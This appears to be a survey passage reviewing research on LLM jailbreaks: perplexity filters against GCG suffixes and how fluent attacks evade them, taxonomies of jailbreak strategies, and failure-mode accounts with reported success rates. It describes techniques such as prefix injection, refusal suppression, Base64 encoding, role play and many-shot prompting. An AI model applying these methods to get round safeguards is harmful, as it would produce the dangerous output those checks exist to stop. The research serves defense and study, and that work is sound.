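Because perplexity is averaged over all the tokens, an attacker can also hide an improbable string in a long prompt. If 20 tokens as improbable as the fragments follow 180 tokens as ordinary as the English request, the prompt's perplexity is only about 12. Jain and colleagues therefore tested a second filter that scores the text in windows of 10 tokens and flags the prompt if any window is too improbable.

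Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. When they ran GCG prompts against five open models, at most 1% got past the whole-prompt filter on any model, and none got past the windowed filter.

Alon and Kamfonas used GPT-2, an older open model, to measure the perplexity of their prompts. Nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000, and every one they counted as a real attack scored above 200. But the 79 jailbreaks that people had written for GPT-4 scored much like ordinary text. A classifier that used both perplexity and length caught 355 of the 359 GCG attacks in the test set and none of the 23 hand-written ones.

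### What the filter blocks by mistake

Jain and colleagues tested a whole-prompt filter and a windowed filter on ordinary instructions. The whole-prompt filter flagged about 6% of the instructions and the windowed filter about 9%, with the windowed rate ranging from 2.5% to 16% depending on which model did the scoring. Jain and colleagues call blocking one harmless query in ten untenable.

False alarms are a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is a GCG attack and the windowed filter catches every one. At a 9% false alarm rate, it also flags about 90 harmless prompts for each attack. Jain and colleagues suggest passing flagged prompts to another defense instead of rejecting them, or using the flags to help find malicious users. The second use suits account monitoring, because a long run of flags is stronger evidence about a customer than a single flag.

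Alon and Kamfonas compared their attacks with about 175,000 ordinary prompts, some of which scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high scores came from very short messages, especially those with code, mathematical expressions, misspellings or words in other languages. Adding prompt length to their classifier helped separate these messages from GCG prompts, which contain a full request plus a long suffix.

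A single typo can make a perplexity filter reject a sentence. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) reports GPT-2's perplexity for "This film is good" as 137. Adding a second "d" to the last word raises it to 1,045. The best single threshold Alon and Kamfonas found was 997, so a filter set there would reject the misspelled sentence.

A large share of these errors affects people who write in less common languages. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that GPT-2 did worse on multilingual text than GPT-Neo, a model trained on more varied data, and attributes this to GPT-2's mostly English training. A better scoring model reduces the problem but can't remove it, because no model has seen every language equally often. Exempting these languages from the filter would let attackers through, because translating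 a prompt into a rarely used language is itself a jailbreak technique and the filter can't tell an attacker from an ordinary speaker.

### When programs write readable text

Early token-level attacks produced gibberish, so a perplexity filter seemed a natural defense against the whole class. That inference failed once automated methods produced fluent text. According to *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024), many methods implicitly enforce fluency, and the use of filters has made low perplexity a constraint that attacks must in effect satisfy. Attackers typically measure perplexity with the target model, while defenders use one strong model for everything, according to the 2024 survey by Yi and colleagues. Scores from different models aren't directly comparable, so an attacker's estimate may be off, but filters still clearly push attacks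 toward low perplexity.

Attacks get fluent text in several ways. PAIR's prompts are fluent because a language model writes them. The gradient-based AutoDAN includes perplexity in its objective. PAL searches for a suffix much as GCG does, but uses a second model to select candidates that people can interpret.

Researchers have disagreed about how hard it is to make GCG produce fluent prompts. Jain and colleagues gave its optimizer a second objective, low perplexity, and varied the weight on it. At a weight of 0.1, prompts almost always passed the whole-prompt filter, but only 20% passed the windowed one, and the attack succeeded about as often as sending the harmful request unaltered. Shortening the suffix from 20 tokens to 10 raised average success from 32% to 52%, and 32% of the prompts passed a filter with a 10-token window. Jain and colleagues still concluded that the optimizers of 2023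 struggled to satisfy both objectives.

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reached a less reassuring result about half a year later. Its experiments use one rule, that the model must never output the word "purple", so that failure is unambiguous. The perplexity filter perfectly separated ordinary adversarial suffixes from natural prompts. But when the researchers adapted the attack to the filter, its prompts had much lower perplexity than natural ones. Getting a model to say one word is probably easier than getting a long harmful answer, which may explain part of the difference from the earlier result. Even so, testing a filter only on attacks that ignore it gives a poor estimate of how well it will work against attackers who know about it.

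The filter thus acts on how readable a prompt is, and the search method matters only through its effect on readability. The filter lets through both DAN, which a person wrote, and a fluent prompt from PAIR because both are readable. A defender deciding whether a perplexity filter will stop a new attack should look at some of its prompts and needn't ask how the attacker found them.

Perplexity is also an imperfect measure of what people find readable. People can read the misspelled film review despite its high perplexity. Meanwhile, some of the GCG prompts that Alon and Kamfonas generated still ended in the search's starting text, a row of 20 exclamation marks. These prompts had a perplexity below 18 because repetition is easy to predict even when it means nothing.

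Other filters use different surface properties. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a detector that flags individual improbable tokens, taking their neighbors into account, so a defender can see which part of a prompt is suspicious. "Token-level" here refers to the detector, not the attacker's search method.

Alon and Kamfonas suggested using perplexity to detect hand-made encodings such as Base64 but hadn't tested it. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes a filter that counts characters per token, which takes less computation. Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, give a string its own token only if it appeared often enough in their training data. Encoded text therefore splits into more and shorter tokens than the same text in plain form, and the filter can flag it without a language model or any knowledge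 of the particular code. It would be unlikely to flag PAIR's prompts, which consist of ordinary words.

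## Sorting by the strategy visible in the prompt

Many schemes sort jailbreaks by prompt strategy, which is what the attacker's text visibly does, because the strategy can't be determined from the text's perplexity or from how it was written. For example, a fluent prompt from PAIR and a prompt typed by hand can both tell the model to play a character. Researchers built most of the early schemes by collecting prompts and reading them.

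### The early collections

Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering*, started with 78 prompts from JailbreakChat, a website where users shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT and voted on them. Three of the researchers classified the prompts independently, beginning with eight patterns from an online guide. They then compared results, merged some patterns, added others and classified everything again. They ended with ten patterns, which they grouped into three types:

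- Pretending changes the setting of the conversation but still asks for the forbidden answer. The prompt may give the model a character or present the exchange as an experiment.
- Attention shifting gives the model another task, such as continuing a story, translating a text or predicting what a program will print. The forbidden answer comes out as part of the result.
- Privilege escalation claims to remove the restrictions, for example by announcing a special mode in which they don't apply.

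A prompt can belong to several types. Pretending appeared in 76 of the 78 prompts, privilege escalation in 14 and attention shifting in 5, so the three types do little to separate the prompts. The ten patterns don't separate them much better, because two kinds of pretending, role play and assigning the model a responsibility, were each at least six times as common as any other pattern.

Liu and colleagues also tried every prompt on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 40 prohibited questions, and judged the answers by hand. Prompts that simulate a jailbreak succeeded most often (93.5%), and prompts that ask the model to run a program succeeded least often (69.0%). These differences are unreliable because the top figure comes from at most two prompts, and every pattern's average includes questions about political campaigning and government decisions, which ChatGPT answered even without a jailbreak. Versions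 of a single prompt also differed more than the patterns did. DAN 9.0 succeeded in all 200 attempts, and DAN 5.0 in only 93 of 200. Liu and colleagues think OpenAI had begun to block the older versions.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, searched many more places, gathering 15,140 prompts posted on Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreaks, mainly from tags users had attached. Three people checked 400 of the prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

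To identify jailbreak strategies, Shen and colleagues used a program to sort jailbreaks into 131 communities of related prompts, then looked at the phrases that recurred within a community. The strategies they name include prompt injection, privilege escalation, deception and virtualization, which moves the request into an imagined setting.

*Don't Listen To Me* (Yu et al., 2024) derives five categories of strategy from 448 jailbreak prompts. Three researchers went through the prompts independently, noted recurring patterns and grouped those into the categories. Disguised intent gives the request an innocent purpose, such as testing a model. Role play assigns a character. Structured response dictates the form of the answer, such as its language. Virtual AI simulation asks the model to imitate another AI system. Hybrid strategies combine several of these.

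*Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes the largest collection, more than 600,000 prompts that over 2,800 people wrote against three models in a competition. Contestants had to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key, because a program could check both and neither did any harm. The prompts mostly override an application's instructions and don't test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so they are closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking in the usual sense.

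Schulhoff and colleagues listed the techniques in earlier papers, including the one by Liu and colleagues, removed duplicates and added new tricks from the competition's prompts, which gave 29 techniques. They also recorded when one technique is a kind of another, as typos are a kind of obfuscation, or a component of another. GPT-4 then labelled 1,000 of the prompts and agreed with the researchers' own labels about 75% of the time.

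### What later researchers did with them

Some researchers adopted an early scheme unchanged. *JailbreakLens* (2024), a system for exploring attacks visually, reused both the prompts and the ten patterns of Liu and colleagues. More often, researchers adapted the early schemes to make their own.

*SoK: PIAtlas*, the most thorough example, compared 44 earlier classifications of jailbreaks and prompt injections. Its own scheme sorts attacks by which part of the text the attacker changed: the instruction itself, its apparent source, how legible it is to an inspector, the reason for complying, the situation or the form of the answer. Of the 1,488 categories in the older schemes, 779 fitted at least one of these six parts. The other 709, nearly half, described something other than how an attacker builds a prompt, such as the attacker's goal or the channel that delivered the text.

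The survey criticizes Schulhoff and colleagues' list of 29 techniques because it isn't derived from a principle. The list also has no class for social engineering, and its techniques overlap.

### Sorting by level of language

In *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience*, Rao, Vashistha and colleagues (2023) start from the principle that jailbreaks exploit the way a model handles language, so they divide jailbreaks by the level of language at which each attack works. They borrow the levels from linguistics but use the terms loosely.

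| Level | What the attacker manipulates | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Orthographic | Spelling, script or encoding | Base64, digits in place of letters |
| Lexical | Particular words or strings | A GCG suffix |
| Morpho-syntactic | The structure of the text | An unfinished sentence for the model to complete |
| Semantic | The meaning of the text | An order to ignore earlier instructions, misleading examples |
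| Pragmatic | What the text conveys in context | Role play, pleading, a harmful task presented as an ordinary one |

They record the attacker's intent separately, as leaking information, producing content that breaks the system's principles, or making the system worse at its job.

Dividing attacks by level of language is cleaner than listing them by name because every class is defined on the same basis. Names like "DAN" and "payload splitting" describe individual tricks that people noticed, so the list grows whenever someone notices another. With levels, the analyst asks which level of language the new trick works at and can usually place it in an existing class. Rao and colleagues believe the five levels cover every attack available to someone who can't access the model's parameters. They don't claim this for the subtypes within each level, which they took from attacks already in circulation.

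Their scheme also handles composite attacks better than a class for mixtures does. One of their example prompts cancels the earlier instructions, tells the model to play a violent character and breaks off in mid-sentence. They label it semantic, pragmatic and morpho-syntactic. *Don't Listen To Me* would class it as a hybrid, a label that doesn't show what the attacker combined.

Separating intent from technique also makes it possible to notice when an attack works in a way the attacker didn't want. Rao and colleagues had people judge a sample of 800 outputs from four models. OPT, an older open model, strayed from its assigned task in 58% of cases but did what the attacker intended in only 11%. Their definition would count all of the 58% as jailbreaks, because it covers any input that deliberately makes a system depart from its developer's purpose, even one that only makes a translation program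 translate into the wrong language.

The levels are hard to apply because every instruction depends on its meaning, including a Base64 message once the model has decoded it. Rao and colleagues call an attack semantic only if meaning plays the most important part, which leaves much to the annotator's judgment. When they sorted the attacks from *Jailbroken* into their levels, they put its requests for poems under both orthographic and pragmatic. Their reported agreement between annotators (a kappa of 0.6) is for judging outputs, so it doesn't show whether two people would assign the same levels.

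The pragmatic level is also very broad, covering personas, persuasion and disguised tasks. Rao and colleagues would place in it all the DAN variants that Shen and colleagues describe, and probably most of the 78 prompts from JailbreakChat. Distinguishing one role-play attack from another requires the subtypes, which come from collecting attacks, as other surveys' categories do.

### What strategy labels are good for

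An analyst can assign a strategy from the prompt's text alone. This helps after an incident, when a company may have the attacker's message but not know how the attacker found it or what happened inside the model. *SoK: PIAtlas* applies its six classes to 13 publicly disclosed injection incidents from 2024 to 2026, and no incident needed more than three classes.

A list of attack strategies is also enough to show what a test set lacks. The same survey found that four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate AI agents' defenses contained no attacks that change the situation, for instance by inventing a fictional world. A high score on those benchmarks is therefore little evidence that a defense stops such attacks.

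A shared vocabulary should let people pool findings of this kind, but the schemes don't yet supply one. For example, they classify translation differently. Liu and colleagues treat it as attention shifting because the model gets a translation job. *Don't Listen To Me* puts an instruction to answer in another language under structured response. *SoK: PIAtlas* counts a request to translate a harmful text as a change to the instruction, but a harmful text already written in another language as obfuscation. Each choice is reasonable, but adding up "translation attacks" across the three schemes would mean counting different things.

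### Where the lists go wrong

Lists assembled from examples tend to put very general classes next to very specific ones. In the scheme of Schulhoff and colleagues, a compound instruction is any prompt that gives two or more instructions, which covers almost every injection in the competition. Context overflow means padding the input so heavily that the model has room for only a short reply. Both are among the 29 techniques, so a chart of how often each technique occurs compares a feature of nearly all prompts with a single trick. The paper is also inconsistent about which technique is most common apart from simple and compound instructions. It is context ignoring in the text and context continuation in the chart's caption.

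The five categories in *Don't Listen To Me* have a milder form of this problem. Imitating another AI system is a kind of role play, so virtual AI simulation looks more like a subclass of role play than a separate category.

The lists also keep growing. Liu and colleagues listed ten patterns in spring 2023, Schulhoff and colleagues listed 29 techniques later that year, and *SoK: PIAtlas* listed 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques in October 2026. Growth is harmless if the upper classes stay the same, because analysts can still compare old and new results at that level. It causes more problems in a flat list, where each addition may change how people label prompts they have already classified.

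A more serious problem is that the collections contain only what people chose to share. Liu and colleagues took all their prompts from one website, which stopped updating after May 2023. Shen and colleagues found that most sharing happened on Discord and Reddit until August 2023, but that websites contributed more than 75% of jailbreak prompts from September. They searched for communities that discussed ChatGPT, so they probably missed tricks developed for other models. Just 28 accounts, which kept refining jailbreaks for over 100 days, produced roughly 250 of the 1,405 jailbreak prompts, an average of nine each.

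A competition distorts the sample differently, because contestants write whatever scores points. Context overflow became popular because ChatGPT tended to continue generating text after the required phrase, which made attempts fail, and because a success against ChatGPT earned double points. The attack forces a short output, so it wouldn't help someone who wants a long harmful answer.

*SoK: PIAtlas* gives some idea of how much the source of the attacks matters. It labelled 4,663 attack templates from public benchmarks and 4,000 from a contest in which people attacked an email assistant and could adapt to its defenses. Obfuscation appeared in 5% of the benchmark templates and 69% of the contest ones, while attacks that change the situation made up 14% and 4%. The contest attackers also imitated trusted parts of the conversation, such as system messages, in 76% of templates. Only 8 of 29 earlier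 schemes in one comparison have a category for this strategy. These are injections, so the percentages don't carry over to jailbreaks, but there is no reason to expect jailbreak collections to be more representative. Liu and colleagues' 97% for pretending describes what JailbreakChat's users posted in early 2023, so a defender can't use it to predict what a determined attacker will try.

### Form and intent

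In *The Art of the Jailbreak* (May 2026), Hossain, Ahad and colleagues criticize existing schemes, including several of these collections, for missing the attacker's intent. They fault *Don't Listen To Me* for confusing style with threat, and Shen and colleagues for sorting harms by OpenAI's usage policy instead of the categories that security teams use.

The criticism of the labels is fair, since readers can't tell from "role play" in a report whether the attacker wanted malware or a stolen password. But earlier researchers did record what attackers wanted, on separate lists. Liu and colleagues tested eight prohibited scenarios, and Shen and colleagues tested thirteen. Rao and colleagues made intent a separate axis of their classification, which largely answers the criticism, but Hossain and colleagues don't discuss that scheme in their review of earlier classifications.

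Hossain and colleagues use 14 classes of cyber-attack instead. They paired each of 125 plainly worded harmful requests with each of 912 sets of strategies from existing jailbreaks, making 114,000 prompts. Six small open language models voted on the class of each request.

The models voted on the plain requests, before any jailbreak strategy was added. All 912 prompts built from one request therefore share its class, whether they use a persona, flattery or an encoding. The 114,000 labels hold only as much information as 125 labels, and by design they don't distinguish one jailbreak technique from another. Hossain and colleagues present them as classes of attack, but in the terms of Maple and colleagues they are classes of hazard.

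The same name can also mean different things. Liu and colleagues use "privilege escalation" for telling the model that it is in a mode without restrictions, while Hossain and colleagues use it for asking for help to gain unauthorized rights on a computer system. The label in an incident log could refer to either, and a prompt could easily involve both.

Knowing the hazard does help defenders who rely on input filters. Hossain and colleagues ran their prompts through Llama Prompt Guard, Meta's small classifier for malicious prompts. Combining a request with strategies tended to make it look benign when the request concerned backdoors, password cracking or privilege escalation, but the classifier still flagged most prompts about malware and data theft. Since every request went through the same 912 sets of strategies, the difference probably comes from the subject of the request. This is a reason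 to label each prompt with both its hazard and its strategy. Hossain and colleagues' dataset allows this, because each record includes the strategies as well as the class. They also rank the strategies within each class, which is more useful than the 14 classes alone.

### Two meanings of "mechanism"

Many schemes are described as sorting jailbreaks by mechanism. "Mechanism" can mean the prompt strategy, such as giving the model a character to play, or the failure mode, which is the weakness in the model or its training that lets the strategy succeed. A reader can identify the strategy from the prompt, but establishing the failure mode takes experiments on a model, or at least a theory of how training works.

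Liu and colleagues define attention shifting by what the prompt does, which is give the model a different task. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) explains the same class by a conflict in training. The model has learned both to continue text and to refuse, and the prompt gives continuing more weight. This explanation may be correct, but Liu and colleagues' method of sorting prompts did not test it.

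*SoK: PIAtlas* distinguishes the "subversion mechanism", the part of the text that the attacker changes, from the "vulnerability channel", the property of the model that makes the change effective. In social engineering, the mechanism is the reason the prompt gives the model to comply. The channel is the model's training to be helpful, together with the susceptibility to social pressure it picked up from human writing. Other schemes are less explicit about this distinction. Giarrusso and colleagues and MLCommons both say they sort attacks by how they work, but many of their classes describe something visible in the prompt.

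An attack's strategy and failure mode can differ. *SoK: PIAtlas* usually classes a GCG suffix as obfuscation because it looks like a meaningless string. But the GCG search picks the string that best makes the model begin its answer by agreeing, an effect that belongs under the form of the answer. Someone who took "obfuscation" as an explanation might try to defend a model by decoding the suffix, which wouldn't help because the harmful request is next to it in plain English.

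## Sorting by why the model fails: competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Schemes that sort jailbreaks by failure mode use how developers train models to identify where refusals are likely to fail. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two failure modes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, and later researchers have extended this division and tried to test it.

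### Two ways for safety training to fail

A developer trains a model to predict text, then to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues trace one failure mode, competing objectives, to conflicts between these goals, and another, mismatched generalization, to the very different amounts of data used to train for each.

Competing objectives is the failure mode in which a prompt makes refusing conflict with the model's other training. In prefix injection, for example, the prompt asks the model to begin its answer with a harmless-looking, enthusiastic phrase. Wei and colleagues argue that the model complies because training penalizes refusing innocuous instructions. Once the phrase is in place, they explain, a refusal would be very unlikely to follow it in the text the model learned from, so the model goes on to answer. Another attack, refusal suppression, forbids the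 words and apologies that refusals usually contain.

Mismatched generalization occurs when a model can handle a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover. This happens because pretraining uses far more varied text than safety training does. For instance, large models learn to read Base64 from pretraining text, but safety examples in Base64 are probably rare or absent, so the model follows Base64 requests that it hasn't learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues put other ciphers, translation, long strings of distracting requests and unusual output formats in the same class.

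Competing objectives and mismatched generalization are hypotheses about training that OpenAI and Anthropic did in private, so Wei and colleagues could only test them indirectly. They built attacks from each hypothesis, then changed the part that should matter if the hypothesis was right. For example, if prefix injection works because a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic opening, then asking the model to open with a plain greeting instead should spoil the attack.

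### Results on three models from 2023

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods, including controls, on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. These models date from spring 2023 and developers have since replaced them, so the success rates are out of date. The comparisons between an attack and its altered version remain more relevant.

The main test used 32 harmful requests that were the same as, or closely resembled, those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to look for weaknesses in their own models. The researchers read every response and marked it as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The table gives the share of on-topic answers for some of the methods.

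| Attack | Failure mode it targets | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | None | 3% | 0% |
| Prefix injection | Competing objectives | 22% | 0% |
| Prefix injection with a plain greeting | Control | 6% | 0% |
| Refusal suppression | Competing objectives | 25% | 16% |
| Refusal suppression with the rules reversed | Control | 0% | 0% |
| Base64 request and Base64 answer | Mismatched generalization | 34% | 38% |
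| Base64 request only | Mismatched generalization | 9% | 0% |
| AIM, a popular role-play prompt | Mainly competing objectives | 75% | 0% |
| Strongest combination | Both | 94% | 81% |

The controls came out as predicted on GPT-4, but the differences rest on few requests. Each request counts for about three percentage points, and prefix injection succeeded seven times while its control succeeded twice. Claude v1.3 refused prefix injection every time, so its results can't show whether prefix injection works better than the control.

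The three best attacks were also tested on 317 requests, written by GPT-4, that neither GPT-4 nor Claude v1.3 would answer directly. The strongest combination succeeded on 93% of the requests for GPT-4 and 87% for Claude. At least one of the three attacks worked on 96% of the requests for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, the least capable of the three, was the most vulnerable to role play, with AIM succeeding 97% of the time. Base64 succeeded only 3% of the time, and in 91% of cases the outcome was unclear because the model couldn't understand the encoded request.

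There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and AIM, a role-play attack, never worked on it. But refusal suppression still worked 16% of the time, and asking for answers without long words worked 25% of the time. Wei and colleagues attribute role play, refusal suppression and style restrictions all to competing objectives. If the three do share that failure mode, training that stopped one of them didn't fix it.

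### Why scale might not help

Wei and colleagues draw two conclusions for defenders. The first is that making models larger will not remove either failure mode.

For competing objectives, they point to the training goal of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model on which they say GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, that training maximizes

reward − β × (distance from the earlier model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

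where the reward covers both helpfulness and safety, and β and γ set how much the other terms count. The last two terms keep the model from losing its general abilities during safety training. They also mean that training always trades safety against staying close to a model that never learned to refuse. A larger model trained toward the same goal faces the same trade, so Wei and colleagues suggest that a full solution may require bringing human values into pretraining itself.

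The formula shows that the objectives conflict, but not that the model must comply with harmful requests. A developer could weight safety heavily enough that the model refuses them nearly every time, though it would also refuse more innocent requests. The argument best supports the claim that increasing a model's size does not by itself change the conflict.

Scale can worsen mismatched generalization because each new ability gives attackers another kind of input to try. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow Base64 requests, while GPT-4 could and sometimes answered harmful ones. Wei and colleagues noted that GPT-4 couldn't reliably read ROT13, a simple letter-substitution cipher, and suggested that a later model might be able to.

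Results from later models don't settle whether the claim about scale alone is correct, because developers have increased scale and changed their safety training at the same time. A fall in attack success rates could come from better safety training.

### Safeguards as capable as the model

The second conclusion is that safeguards may need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which Wei and colleagues call safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't detect a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers can't recognize harm in an obfuscated answer they can't decode. Attackers can also use the model's own abilities against it. In one tested attack, GPT-4 picked out the sensitive phrases in a request so that the attacker could disguise them.

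The character-counting filter in *Broken-Token* limits the argument for safety-capability parity because it can flag an encoded message without decoding it. But it can't distinguish harmful encoded messages from harmless ones, so parity matters most when the defender wants to block only harmful inputs.

### A third weakness and a picture of training

*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González et al., preprint 2025, journal version 2026) recasts the two failure modes as regions of the text that a model trains on. The largest region is the pretraining text. Two smaller regions come from preference data, such as the rated answers used in RLHF. One contains helpful responses and the other harmful responses. These two overlap, since an answer can be useful to the person asking and harmful to others.

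This picture gives each weakness a place:

- Competing objectives lie in the overlap, where training pulls the model toward helping and toward refusing.
- Mismatched generalization lies in the part of the pretraining text that the preference data doesn't reach.
- Lack of robustness, the weakness they add, lies inside the harmful region where examples are too sparse. A small change to a request can then tip the model from refusing to answering.

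Attacks that use techniques from at least two of these groups go into the mixed class.

Giving a model the ability to read images can create new jailbreaks. Developers can scrape pretraining data from the web, but people have to produce safety examples, so the range of inputs that safety training misses is likely to grow faster than the range it covers. The same account suggests that more safety data won't help equally against all jailbreaks. New examples can cover inputs that safety training missed or barely covered, but where the model's goals conflict, the developer also has to decide which goal should take priority.

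GCG is a reason to consider adding a third weakness to competing objectives and mismatched generalization. A GCG prompt contains the harmful request in plain English, which safety training surely covers, and its suffix contains no readable instruction that competes with refusing. Peláez-González and colleagues class GCG as an attack on robustness.

But the robustness class is hard to separate from mismatched generalization, because the first weakness comes from too few examples in the safety data and the second from none. GCG's strings of odd tokens presumably appear in no safety data, so the whole prompt could also count as mismatched generalization. The robustness class also includes attacks that barely resemble GCG. One of its 18 text methods is TAP, which writes readable prompts and extends PAIR by exploring several lines of attack at once, though the taxonomy describes a procedure that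 matches PAIR under competing objectives.

Mismatched generalization can be split further into input and output mismatches, a distinction more useful to a defender. An input mismatch is an unfamiliar kind of request, such as one in a rare language, and a provider can screen both the request and the answer. In an output mismatch, the attacker interferes with the answer as the model generates it, for example by writing its first words or changing the sampling settings. Checking the request does little against this, so Peláez-González and colleagues advise providers not to offer such controls.

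### Four vulnerabilities and a defense for each

Zhou, Sun and Meng (2026), in *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, classify 43 methods from 36 papers. They argue that most earlier surveys explain how attackers proceed but not why the attacks succeed, which leaves defenders reacting to one attack after another. Their scheme has four types of vulnerability, two that arise in training and two when the model processes a prompt and generates an answer.

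| Type | Weakness | Example | Proposed defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution | Safety training has few examples of this kind of input | ArtPrompt, which draws sensitive words as pictures made of text characters | Safety training in more languages and domains; detection of unusual inputs |
| Implicit pattern | The model has absorbed human habits, such as staying in a role or yielding to persuasion | Persona modulation, which uses a model to develop personas likely to comply | Training on adversarial examples of role play and appeals to authority |
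| Attention dilution | The model has a limited amount of attention to spread over its input | Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example exchanges | Splitting the input into segments; monitoring attention |
| Prefix dependency | The model builds on what it has already generated and rarely turns back | GCG | Safety checks during and after generation |

The out-of-distribution type closely matches mismatched generalization. Competing objectives does not match any single type. Wei and colleagues trace both prefix injection and role play to it, but the second step in their explanation of prefix injection fits prefix dependency, while role play falls mostly under implicit patterns.

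Zhou and colleagues write a formula for what each type of attack maximizes. For attention dilution, the central quantity is

D = (length of the prompt / length of the original request) × (attention on distracting tokens / attention on harmful tokens)

Suppose an attacker surrounds a 20-token request with 380 tokens of other text, making the prompt 20 times as long as the request. If the model spreads its attention evenly, the other text receives 19 times as much attention as the request, so D = 20 × 19 = 380. If the request keeps half of the attention, the other text receives the same amount, so D = 20 × 1 = 20.

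Zhou and colleagues divide attention dilution into context extension, where the length ratio dominates, and context contamination, where the attention ratio dominates. As in the example, adding text tends to raise both ratios, which makes the two subclasses hard to separate. Their table labels 28 methods as context extension, and it also labels 20 of these, and no others, as context contamination. They acknowledge that attacks often do both at once and that researchers still need to separate the effects.

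The four types overlap as well. In the same table, 31 of the 43 methods exploit more than one type, and two exploit all four. Some labels are also doubtful. Zhou and colleagues give PAIR an attention dilution label because it accumulates conversation history over its attempts, but that history belongs to the attacking model. The target sees only the latest prompt, so its input doesn't grow with each attempt.

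A defender who uses the scheme therefore often gets several recommendations for one attack. They may all help, but the scheme doesn't show which weakness mattered most. Zhou and colleagues say there is no principled way to work out how much each mechanism contributes to an attack's success when several are present.

### What the correlations measure

Zhou and colleagues also record how attackers carry out each method: whether it needs one query or many, whether its text is natural, which models it uses and targets, and whether a language model helps to write or judge the prompts. They then test whether each of 11 such properties is associated with each of the nine vulnerability subclasses. They apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to these 99 tests to limit the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

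One of the significant results links white-box prefix attacks, the subclass that contains GCG, to unnatural text (r = 0.57). Another shows that the same subclass tends not to appear in tests on closed models (r = −0.53). Both are correlations between yes-or-no labels, and the first can be checked from the published table of methods:

| | Unnatural text | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
| White-box prefix attacks | 4 | 1 |
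| Other methods | 4 | 34 |

For such a table the correlation is the difference between the diagonal products, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

r = (4 × 34 − 1 × 4) / √(5 × 38 × 8 × 35) = 132 / 230.7 ≈ 0.57

The −0.53 comes from the same five methods. One of them targeted at least one closed model, compared with 33 of the other 38.

A correlation based on five methods is fragile, and these five aren't independent, since Faster-GCG modifies GCG. Zhou and colleagues caution that the results are tendencies in current research, but they report that dropping any single method doesn't overturn the significant results. The link with closed models also follows largely from the definitions, because these attacks need the model's weights.

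None of the 99 tests involves a defense. The correlations show which properties tend to occur together in published attacks, and this can sometimes help a defender. For example, a white-box prefix attack probably has unnatural text, so a perplexity filter is worth trying. But the table of four types matches defenses to vulnerabilities by reasoning from how each weakness is supposed to work. Zhou and colleagues call this matching a sketch and leave a systematic analysis of defenses to others.

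They also say that the scheme can help researchers anticipate the structural properties of new attacks, and support this with a case study. Predicting that an attack will need many queries, for instance, is easier than predicting which safeguard will stop it. The second kind of prediction requires a test on attacks that the scheme's makers haven't seen.

Some quantities in their formulas can't yet be measured either. Prefix dependency, for example, includes a term for how well a model can notice and correct its own mistakes while generating. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future research on the inner workings of models could measure this ability. Until then, analysts have to judge from a description of an attack whether it was low.

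### Attacks that fit more than one failure mode

The three schemes agree at least partly on ciphers and translation but differ on almost everything else. A dash in this table means that the scheme doesn't discuss the attack.

| Attack | Wei and colleagues | Peláez-González and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciphers | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization (input) | Out-of-distribution and attention dilution |
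| Translation into rarely covered languages | Mismatched generalization | Mismatched generalization (input) | Out-of-distribution and implicit pattern |
| Making the answer open with agreement | Competing objectives | Mismatched generalization (output) | Prefix dependency |
| Role play | Competing objectives | Competing objectives | Implicit pattern and attention dilution |
| GCG | – | Lack of robustness | Prefix dependency and implicit pattern |
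| Many-shot jailbreaking | – | Competing objectives | Out-of-distribution, implicit pattern and attention dilution |

The two schemes classify attacks that make an answer open with agreement differently, partly because they consider different methods. Wei and colleagues consider prompts that ask the model for a particular opening, while Peláez-González and colleagues consider attackers who write the opening into the answer themselves. In both cases, the model continues an answer that has begun to comply. Wei and colleagues attribute this to tendencies learned in pretraining, while Peláez-González and colleagues attribute it to safety data with few answers that begin to comply and then refuse, and both explanations could be true.

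Wei and colleagues' own experiments contain similar cases. Their Base64 attack worked much better when the answer was also in Base64. They take this as a sign that what the model has already written in its answer affects whether it refuses, and they note that prefix injection exploits the same property. So an attack they built to show mismatched generalization may owe much of its success to the mechanism they describe under competing objectives. They also list requests for JSON as an example of mismatched generalization, but they class style attacks under competing objectives, and one of those asks for JSON too.

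Their most successful attacks deliberately combine the two failure modes. The simplest combination uses prefix injection, refusal suppression and Base64. It succeeded 56% of the time on GPT-4, more often than any of the three alone, but that result doesn't show how much each failure mode contributed.

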